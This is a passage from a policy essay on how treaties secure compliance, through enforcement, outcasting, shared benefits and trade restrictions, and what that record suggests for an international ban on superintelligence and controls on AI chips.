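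Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive considerable cheating, much as American highways work well enough with average speeds perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. States that gain from a treaty will keep it even if some others do not, so they think the danger of free riding has been exaggerated. In Barrett's four-member treaty, for example, the members keep the ban while six outsiders ignore it. But these examples are a poor guide to a ban on superintelligence, where a single violation could deprive everyone of the benefit. Chayes and Chayes themselves expect security treaties to need stricter compliance. They also accept coercion in egregious cases, and a secret superintelligence project would surely be one. They note that American pressure in the 1970s ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for plants that could have produced bomb material.

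### Why high compliance may mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high and punishment rare, but deny that this makes punishment unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a rival district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her district's orchestra now plays easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to be broken.

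Depth is the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for keeping the deal. If cheating is punished by a temporary return to high tariffs, the punishment must last two periods to sustain a 5% cut. Sustaining a cut of about 37% requires a threat to end the deal permanently, and no threat to return to high tariffs can sustain a larger cut. The figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but the pattern holds whenever the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for keeping the deal.

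Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements in their survey of arms control. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1979, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They also cite studies which found that the original Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. In 1990, however, the parties agreed to replace its 50% cut with a complete phase-out. The agreements that reduced missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit their argument less well, because they were deep and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without a treaty.

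Some breaches are also hard to blame on confusion or incapacity. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than they had announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding firmly to those it knew of or suspected.

Both schools cite the treaties against oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, these treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Nobody could watch the captains, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive, but inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and compliance came close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes credit the better design of the rule. Downs and colleagues point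 out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that one day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine.

The two explanations are compatible, since the new rule made a breach both easy to see and expensive. The same reasoning favours rules about AI hardware, because inspectors can count chips and check where they are, whereas outsiders cannot easily observe a training run.

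Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked for a link between depth and enforcement in 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and strength of enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

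That association is strong, but the measure of depth is crude because it counts all the change in behaviour since an agreement was signed, including change that would have happened anyway. The correlation also cannot show whether penalties made deeper cooperation possible or whether governments that already wanted to change were less afraid of penalties. Still, the correlation is evidence against the view that enforcement clauses don't matter. Downs adds that the rarity of punishment proves nothing either way, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

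### Enforcement without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that international law can be enforced even though international organisations have almost no police or soldiers of their own. Sceptics have long concluded from this lack that nobody enforces it, but a group can also enforce its rules by shutting a violator out of the benefits of cooperation and membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. The medieval Church did this when it excommunicated people. The World Trade Organization rules on disputes and leaves the penalty to its members, by allowing the country that wins to withdraw trade benefits from the loser.

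A dispute over ivory in 1989 shows how outcasting can work alongside persuasion. The parties to the convention on trade in endangered species had voted to ban commercial trade in ivory, but the convention let any country opt out, and Japan was a major importer. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the United States hinted at trade sanctions, and there was open talk of refusing Japan's offer to host the next conference. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its environment agency explained that it wished "to avoid isolation in the international community."

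Hathaway and Shapiro name three limits of outcasting: it depends on there being benefits to withhold, it favours the powerful over the weak, and it is non-violent. All three matter for an AI ban. The main benefit of the ban is safety from superintelligence, and the parties cannot withhold that from one country while providing it to the rest. They would have to withhold something else, such as chips, shared technology or trade. Shutting out a small country that depends on imported chips might be easy, but shutting out the United States or China would hurt almost everyone who tried. And a government close to a decisive advantage in AI may accept isolation to get it, in which case only force could stop it.

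### What the pooled evidence shows

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. It used methods from medicine. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. In the Nautilus interview *Do international treaties work?*, he said that only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to be combined.

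Combining studies in this way is called meta-analysis. Researchers convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The team compared the averages for treaties in six policy fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only trade and finance treaties showed measurable progress towards their aims.

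The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with greater effectiveness. Poirier and Hoffman use "enforcement" to mean measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Expulsion is the plainest form of outcasting. This finding supports the enforcement school and challenges Chayes and Chayes, who put much of their faith in transparency.

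But another finding fits the managerial school better. Hoffman and colleagues found that where treaties did have effects, these seemed to come from socialisation (governments absorbing new norms by dealing with one another) rather than from slower legal processes. If so, some of what a treaty achieves may come from the negotiations and meetings around it.

The meta-analysis can be no better than the studies it combines. Countries are not randomly assigned to treaties, so most of these studies compared countries that joined with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. Such comparisons miss much of what the most successful treaties do. If almost every state joins, few outsiders remain for comparison. If a treaty also changes how outsiders behave, for instance by making a weapon disreputable, members and outsiders will look alike and the treaty will seem to have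 failed.

The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments also choose which treaties carry penalties. They may accept penalties mainly where they already want the treaty to work, in which case some of the apparent effect of penalties would come from the governments' own determination. The null result for transparency is little evidence about intrusive inspection, since "transparency" in many treaties means that governments file reports about themselves. No penalty can deter a secret training run unless somebody is likely to find it. An average over human rights, shipping and arms treaties is also weak evidence about any particular AI treaty, but it is enough that someone who proposes an AI treaty with reporting and no penalties must now argue, rather than assume, that it would change much.

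### Would the members have complied anyway?

Selection is the most serious difficulty in all this research, because the states that join a treaty may be those that would have complied anyway. Suppose that 100 countries can join a ban on training runs above some ceiling. Eighty of them do not intend to exceed it, and 76 of those join. The other 20 do intend to exceed it, and four of those join but exceed it anyway. Of the 80 members, 76 comply, or 95%. Of the 20 outsiders, only four stay below the ceiling, or 20%. A simple comparison would make it seem that the treaty had raised compliance from 20% to 95%, although no country had changed its plans.

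Political scientists debated this problem in studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade without the Fund's approval. Countries can join the IMF and delay accepting Article VIII for years, so researchers can compare members that have accepted it with members that have not. Beth Simmons made this comparison in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) and found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for differences in their economies. She concluded that the legal commitment mattered, partly because breaking it would damage a government's reputation.

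Jana von Stein disagreed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The Fund preferred countries to remove their restrictions before they accepted Article VIII, so acceptance might show which governments were already prepared to comply rather than cause them to comply. Some of the reasons a government is prepared, such as its leaders' commitment to open markets, do not appear in economic statistics. Von Stein used a statistical model to estimate how far these hidden factors influence both the decision to accept and later behaviour. After she allowed for them, accepting Article VIII had little effect.

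Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection was a real problem but addressed it differently, by matching countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that looked equally likely to accept it but had not. They still found that the commitment made a difference. Neither method settles the matter, because matching can only account for characteristics that have been measured, and von Stein's model depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones.

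A treaty that only screens out states unlikely to comply can still be useful. If joining is difficult for a government that means to cheat, for example because it must first admit inspectors and declare its data centres, then a government's decision to join is some evidence of its intentions. In Aarne and Petrie's race model, an agreement can collapse just because each side suspects the other, so a credible signal would be valuable. But it would not restrain the states that stay outside.

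### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

If deep treaties need strong penalties, and strong penalties deter governments from joining, the drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between demanding a lot of states and including many of them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this with 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They then estimated each feature's effect on the number of ratifications, controlling for the treaty's age, subject and other features.

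| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Numerical targets seem to deter countries from joining a treaty, but monitoring and enforcement do not. Bernauer and colleagues take this as moderately good news, since it suggests that negotiators need not weaken a treaty to attract members. The Montreal Protocol combines targets, monitoring, enforcement and help for developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it by the end of their study. The estimated effect of help for developing countries looks too large to come from the help alone, because many of the treaties that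 offer it are flagship United Nations agreements that most countries would join anyway.

The result for enforcement is less reassuring than it first appears. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 44%, so enforcement could easily have a moderate deterrent effect. Bernauer and colleagues also could not distinguish strong penalties from weak ones. They accept that many of the provisions may be little more than nominal, and a government has no reason to avoid a treaty over a penalty it never expects to face.

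The study also includes only concluded treaties. If governments weaken a text during negotiations because an important state objects to real penalties, the finished treaty will look popular and the data won't show that penalties were dropped. Counting ratifications also hides how much a treaty requires of each country. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counts as a treaty with numerical targets, but its emissions limits applied only to a listed group of mostly rich countries, so most of the countries that ratified it had no targets to meet.

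Well over a hundred states could similarly ratify an AI ban without any of the few states it was meant to restrain doing so.

### What to expect from light oversight and from a costly ban

The managerial approach would suit a treaty that required only light oversight from governments, such as registering large training runs, licensing developers and sharing the results of safety tests. Most governments could do this without giving up anything they valued, so many would probably join and few would have much reason to cheat. Failures would come mainly from ministries that had nobody able to audit a training run, or from disputes about which systems the rules covered. Training for officials, model laws and a procedure for settling such disputes would help more than sanctions. Because people might mistake a high rate of compliance for success, the treaty body would also have to examine what developers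 had done differently because of the treaty.

Oversight would no longer be light if a regulator could delay or forbid a leading company's next model. The company's government would then be as tempted to break the treaty as it would be under a ban, so the treaty would need similar penalties.

A ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be among the deepest treaties ever attempted, at least for the United States and China. Downs and colleagues suggest that a deep agreement can survive by admitting only states that will rarely need to break it. That may work for trade, but an AI ban must include the states with the most reason to break it, because they are the ones it has to restrain. The penalties would therefore have to deter the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to punish.

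Timing makes a ban on dangerous AI harder to enforce than a trade agreement. Trading partners can retaliate against tariff violations months or years later, but a country that gained a decisive lead from a secret training run might be beyond punishment by the time anyone responded. Penalties for breaking an AI ban would therefore have to take effect before the forbidden system was finished, which requires early detection and a response the parties have agreed in advance.

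A ban would need less enforcement, however, if leaders in Washington and Beijing came to fear superintelligence themselves, because they would be less inclined to build it. Although Downs and colleagues stress punishment, they think that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Such changes can also weaken a treaty. In 1996, they saw signs that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were weakening as the weapons became relatively cheaper. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling much faster than the relative cost of those weapons did.

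## Can shared technology and money bring states in?

Treaty members can pay outsiders to join as well as penalise them for staying out. In Barrett's ten-state example, the treaty stops at four members, which gain 2 each, because any further state would be better off by 7 if it stayed out. The four could bring in the other six by paying each of them slightly more than 7. Each of the four would then gain 20 from full compliance and pay out about 10.5, which leaves about 9.5 instead of 2.

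Each of the four would do even better by leaving and letting the others pay. The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) that payments enlarge such an agreement only if some members are committed to staying. An AI treaty would need that commitment from the United States and China, because they have most of what other countries would want. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at about 15%.

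### Nuclear help for states that gave up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information."

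Much of the practical help comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also carries out the inspections. Its technical cooperation programme helps countries treat cancer with radiation, control insect pests and train nuclear regulators. In the early 2020s, the programme's main fund had a target of about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. Divided among the roughly 150 countries and territories where the agency worked, that is about €600,000 each, which could hardly persuade a government to give up nuclear weapons. The IAEA also helps members that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan.

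The right to civil nuclear power probably mattered more than the aid. West Germany, Japan and Italy pressed for terms that would protect their growing nuclear industries. Article IV, which guarantees this right, made the treaty acceptable to them but gave them no reason to join, since they could already build reactors. Argentina and Brazil could have had the same terms from the start, but they joined only in the 1990s, after civilian governments had ended their nuclear rivalry.

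A promise of technology brought at least one state into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear power stations, but the Soviet Union collapsed before it had built any. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors, which an American-led consortium was to finish by about 2003. Oil shipments often ran late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until 2002. The deal broke down soon afterwards, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and each government could then say that the other had broken its word.

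A state can also use nuclear help to build a weapon. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear device, which it set off in May 1974 and called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010.

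India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its test shows the danger of sharing technology on an unverified promise rather than a failure of the treaty's bargain. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule that buyers must open all nuclear sites to inspection. India gained access to civil nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty, which made that access look less like a reward reserved for members.

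Statistical research suggests that the danger extends beyond India. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar pattern in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) for IAEA projects related to nuclear fuel. Part of the association may arise because governments already considering a bomb have an extra reason to seek civilian help.

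### Chemical training and an unmeasurable promise

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar clause. Under Article XI, parties undertake to exchange chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. The organisation that administers the convention spends roughly a tenth of its regular budget, or about €7 million a year, on cooperation and assistance. One programme trains a few dozen chemists and engineers each year for about ten weeks. In 2023 the organisation also opened a laboratory and training centre, which cost about €34 million and was funded mostly by donations.

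The convention has 193 parties, but there is little evidence that Article XI brought many of them in. Most had no chemical weapons to give up, and the convention restricts trade with non-members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons that outweigh benefits such as training courses. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

Article XI has also caused a long dispute. About forty countries coordinate their export controls on sensitive chemicals and equipment through the informal Australia Group, and they apply those controls even to other parties. Many developing countries say this breaks the promise of Article XI, while the exporters say the controls keep weapons from spreading. Because the article sets no amounts or deadlines, neither side can prove its case.

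### The fund that helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol provides much better evidence that money can persuade states to join. China and India stayed out when other governments agreed the protocol in 1987. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, which then needed gases the protocol restricted, and both argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Their growing production could eventually have undone much of what the others achieved.

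In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if countries such as China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Both governments had made aid a condition of joining, and both joined within two years of getting it. The protocol also threatened outsiders with trade restrictions, so it is unclear exactly how much the money alone contributed. Aid seems to matter in other treaties too, since Bernauer and colleagues found that help for developing countries was associated with far more ratifications than any other treaty feature they examined.

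About fifty industrialised countries pay into the fund, in proportion to their United Nations dues. The United States is the largest contributor, usually providing between a fifth and a quarter of the total. For 2024 to 2026 the parties set a budget of $965 million, and the fund has spent more than $4 billion since 1991. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on its executive committee. A contested decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so the donors cannot change the terms alone.

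Under the fund's rules, a company that took money to convert a factory had to destroy or disable the old equipment. Later agreements paid governments in instalments after independent checks that consumption had fallen. The London amendments also protect recipients by acknowledging that their ability to comply will depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that considers the help inadequate can notify the other parties, who must discuss the complaint at their next meeting and may not open a non-compliance case in the meantime.

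Money was easier to obtain than technology. Governments had promised to transfer technology, but private firms owned it. When Indian companies sought to make HFC-134a, one of the main substitutes for CFCs, a Western producer reportedly quoted $25 million for the know-how, which the companies considered far too much.

### What an AI treaty could offer

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly benefits members by letting them keep using AI chips, under the continuous supervision that Article VII requires. The treaty body would normally approve sales of chips between members. Scher and colleagues compare this arrangement to nuclear practice, in which a country may hold nuclear material because inspectors check how it is used.

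Permission to use chips is easy to grant, but a country that already has chips would only keep part of a freedom it had before the treaty. The offer becomes attractive if outsiders cannot get chips, so its appeal depends on trade restrictions. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent supervised chips in member countries over the internet unless the members forbade it, so a country that only wanted to run models might get most of the benefit without joining.

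MIRI's proposal would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. A ban could make this access cheaper to provide, because chips that may no longer train frontier models can still run existing ones. Richer members would give technical help and share poorer members' costs. The proposal would pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that hiring them would cost a rogue state more. The United States, Europe and Japan did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

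*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a broader bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute, partly to compensate the rest for accepting the limits. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, because many people in poorer countries feel that nuclear assistance fell short of what it promised.

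Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that an offer of access to AI models may duplicate what people can already get. In January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, and several good models were free to download. A treaty cannot reward its members with something that everyone else has too. Lower prices could still help. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, cost $18, about 9% of monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. They noted that prices were falling quickly.

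About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and cheap models are of little use to them without cables and electricity. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco and Adan (2026) warn that poorer countries risk being locked into dependence on foreign technology, and propose ways to finance compute, data and algorithms for local AI industries. A treaty fund could draw on these proposals, but local industries would also make diversion easier.

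An AI fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund could work for countries with few chips, but it would not work for governments that hope to build superintelligence. The Multilateral Fund's committee could pay the extra cost of compliance because engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory. An AI fund could similarly pay a country with few chips to register its clusters, train officials and receive inspectors, but nobody could put a convincing price on giving up superintelligence.

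### Chips that a recipient could turn to forbidden training

Suppose the members of an AI treaty gave a developing country 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices. On the assumptions used earlier for smaller clusters, these could perform the 10^24 operations of a forbidden training run in about 28 hours. A government that seized the cluster could therefore break the ban before the other members had agreed on a response. By contrast, India's reactor had been running for almost fourteen years before the 1974 nuclear test.

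O'Keefe raises this danger himself and concludes that benefits must be useful to the recipient but of little use to a state that defects. Scher and colleagues apply the same principle to trade. Chips usually last only a few years, but a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave and keep making chips for many years. Each sale of chipmaking equipment would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China.

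The draft treaty also provides for technical safeguards. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a cluster with slow cables could run models for users but not train a large one. Its owner could replace the cables, so the cluster would need monitoring. The draft also allows for chips that the executive council could disable remotely. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the chip-level controls on which most treaty proposals depend do not yet exist at the standard required. Scher and colleagues expected controls that could withstand a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. Until they are ready, it is safer to keep the chips in a trusted country and let recipients use them remotely.

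Remote access is not completely safe either, because a recipient could use a strong model to help with forbidden AI research, which is harder to detect than a large training run. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies classify what their customers are computing and that developers offer models through controlled interfaces. These measures would make misuse harder, but they would also let the provider see what a foreign government was doing.

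### Access that a provider could cut off

Keeping the chips abroad protects the other members from diversion, but the host could break its promise and cut the recipient off. A hospital system that runs on the foreign cluster would then stop working, and the country may by then have given up its own chips or let its researchers leave. Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawing such help could leave a country more dependent than if it had never received any. They also note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

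The table shows how each kind of benefit divides the risk between giver and receiver.

| Benefit | Could it help with forbidden work? | Could the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Yes, unless inspectors or locks prevent it | Not without force or a working remote switch |
| Time on a cluster abroad | Only if the host fails to notice | Yes, at once |
| Access to a finished model | Somewhat, by assisting research | Yes, at once |
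| A copy of a model | Yes, through further training | No |
| Chipmaking machines | Yes, for many years | Only the spare parts and servicing |
| Money | Indirectly | Only later payments |

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the G7 countries give enforceable guarantees of safe and lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. A guarantee is better than a statement of goodwill, but no court could make the United States or China keep a computing cluster running. The ozone treaty shields a country from penalties while it waits for help. An AI treaty could reasonably do the same for late reports or unpaid dues, but excusing a superintelligence project this way would be dangerous.

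Exchanging benefits for restraint in small steps would work better. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union. Under an agreement of January 1994, it first sent at least 200 of them to Russia over ten months, while Russia delivered fuel for Ukrainian power stations. Either side could have stopped if the other had not done its part. In December 1994 Russia also promised, with the United States and Britain, to respect Ukraine's borders. That promise had to hold after the last warhead had gone, and Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014.

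An AI treaty could give a country computing time each quarter as it registered its chips and admitted inspectors. Donors could pay several years of contributions in advance into a fund in which recipients held half the votes, and could place the shared clusters in more than one country. These steps would limit what either side could lose at any one time, but the imbalance would remain, because a country that has kept its promises for ten years has little left to withhold, while its providers can still cut off access. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would have to agree before disabling a member's chips, so neither the United States nor China could do so alone. However, a recipient would have no protection if both agreed, and a violator might escape if either supported it.

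### Rival offers without conditions

Benefits give members a reason to accept limits only if they cannot get the same benefits elsewhere on easier terms. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in China. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the plan is to build the widest possible coalition around access and development, which means having few shared rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for giving the organisation binding safety standards, a technology transfer fund financed by advanced members, and a shared pool of compute. These changes would bring it much closer to the nuclear bargain, in which states accept limits in return for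 access to technology.

The United States has encouraged a looser approach through the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. In a statement of 2 September, published by the G20 Research Group (2026), ministers promised to share the benefits of AI widely, but left the work to companies and research institutions that volunteer. On 24 September the Oxford AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*, on how the group could help share computing power. The initiative's earlier *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. The G20's scheme has no comparable measures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also proposes controlled flows of compute, data and algorithms to developing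 countries, and cites the World Trade Organization's rules on technology transfer as a precedent.

A government can currently accept help from both the United States and China without restricting anything. The two countries compete for customers and allies, which makes their offers more believable but discourages either from attaching demanding conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that a leading state may support benefit sharing to gain a larger share of the world market. If both countries joined a treaty, they could attach the same conditions to their help, and other countries would have few alternatives.

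Aid would not bring in the United States or China, but trade between them might help. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally allow these sales once both countries were members, which would benefit China substantially. It would also reduce American leverage, since China would keep the chips if it later withdrew. The separate rule on chipmaking machines limits that risk, because the chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and the United States could still veto sales of the machines needed to replace them.

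## Can trade restrictions make staying out too costly?

Besides rewarding states that join, a treaty can penalise those that stay out by restricting its members' trade with them. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), such restrictions are one of the two most common ways treaties deal with non-parties. The other is to require members to encourage non-parties to join.

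In Barrett's ten-state example, a small penalty on outsiders could raise a treaty's membership from eight states to all ten. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence on whether this works in practice, because it restricted trade with non-parties and every state eventually joined.

### How the ozone treaty penalised outsiders

Article 4 of the protocol introduced its trade restrictions in stages, so governments had time to join before each one took effect.

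| Deadline | What parties had to do about trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Stop importing the main CFCs and halons (gases for refrigeration and fire extinguishers) |
| January 1993 | Stop exporting them |
| May 1993 | Stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol cans and other listed products that contained them |
| January 1994 | Decide whether to restrict products made with these gases but not containing them |

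The original 1987 export rule, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, applied only to developing countries. Rich countries could still sell to countries outside the treaty, but from 1993 they had to count those sales towards their own consumption, which the treaty limited. Exporters therefore had a reason to urge their customers to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban all members from exporting to non-members.

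A non-party is exempt from the restrictions if it submits data showing that it fully complies and a meeting of the parties agrees. The penalty therefore falls on states that keep using the gases, whether or not they have joined the protocol. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the protocol's timetable largely to protect its exports.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol later added more gases, and each addition needed fresh ratifications. Under the current text in UNEP's *Article 4*, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular gas counts as a non-party for trade in that gas. A government that joined on the easy terms of 1987 and ignored everything that followed would therefore lose some trade.

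The parties dropped their plan to restrict products made with CFCs after a panel of experts advised in 1993 that finding the tiny amounts left in them would cost far more than it was worth. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and freeze food, and the finished goods often held no detectable trace.

### Did the restrictions bring everyone in?

About 30 states belonged to the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in January 1989. By September 1997 the number had grown to 163, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The last states joined in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

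According to the OECD study, the effect of the trade restrictions can't be separated from that of the Multilateral Fund and everything else that changed in those years. But countries joined at different times and in different circumstances, which gives some indication of why they joined.

South Korea is the strongest evidence that the trade restrictions worked. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient, so a refusal to sell it CFCs would not have hurt it for long. By early estimates, adapting would also have cost it far more than the fund seemed likely to pay. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

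Much of that threat was the plan to restrict goods made with CFCs, which the parties abandoned a year later. A threat can evidently influence a government before anyone knows how to carry it out. Drafters of an AI treaty could not count on the same effect, because governments would ask at the outset how customs officers would recognise the goods.

The trade restrictions had much less effect on countries that exported little. The treaty had included them since 1987, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before the parties created the fund in 1990. After the fund helped bring in China and India, the markets still open to non-parties were much smaller, and nearly every remaining country was better off joining.

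Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled when countries ratified, assuming that each government's decision could speed up or delay the others'. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the work as showing that early members caused others to join because of the trade ban, as the tipping-point theory predicts. But ratification dates are indirect evidence, since many governments were also reacting to the same news about the ozone hole and the same offer of money.

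Cheap substitutes for CFCs made all of this easier. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Many companies then eliminated CFCs faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. Complying with the treaty therefore cost less than governments had expected in 1987, and a moderate penalty was enough. A state that gives up superintelligence can keep using existing AI, but it will not regard that as a substitute if it believes superintelligence would bring decisive power.

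### Chemicals that non-parties cannot buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into three lists and places the tightest limits on trade with non-parties for chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. It has banned parties from trading nerve agents and similar substances with non-parties since April 1997. In April 2000, the ban widened to chemicals with some commercial uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks. Parties can still export chemicals that industry uses in bulk to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for permitted purposes and will stay in the country.

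These rules worked partly by giving companies a reason to support the convention. While the United States Senate was debating it in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales. The industry might have opposed the convention's inspections, but it lobbied for the convention instead. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect, though senators had other reasons too.

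The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join, because the chemicals involved make up a tiny part of any country's trade. The parties have also exempted weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for retail sale, which would have been tedious to police. AI chips would be much more valuable to withhold, but an AI treaty would similarly have to distinguish data-centre chips from the processors in phones and games consoles.

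### A tariff on everything outsiders sell

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a more general penalty. Each member of his club would keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making the goods caused emissions.

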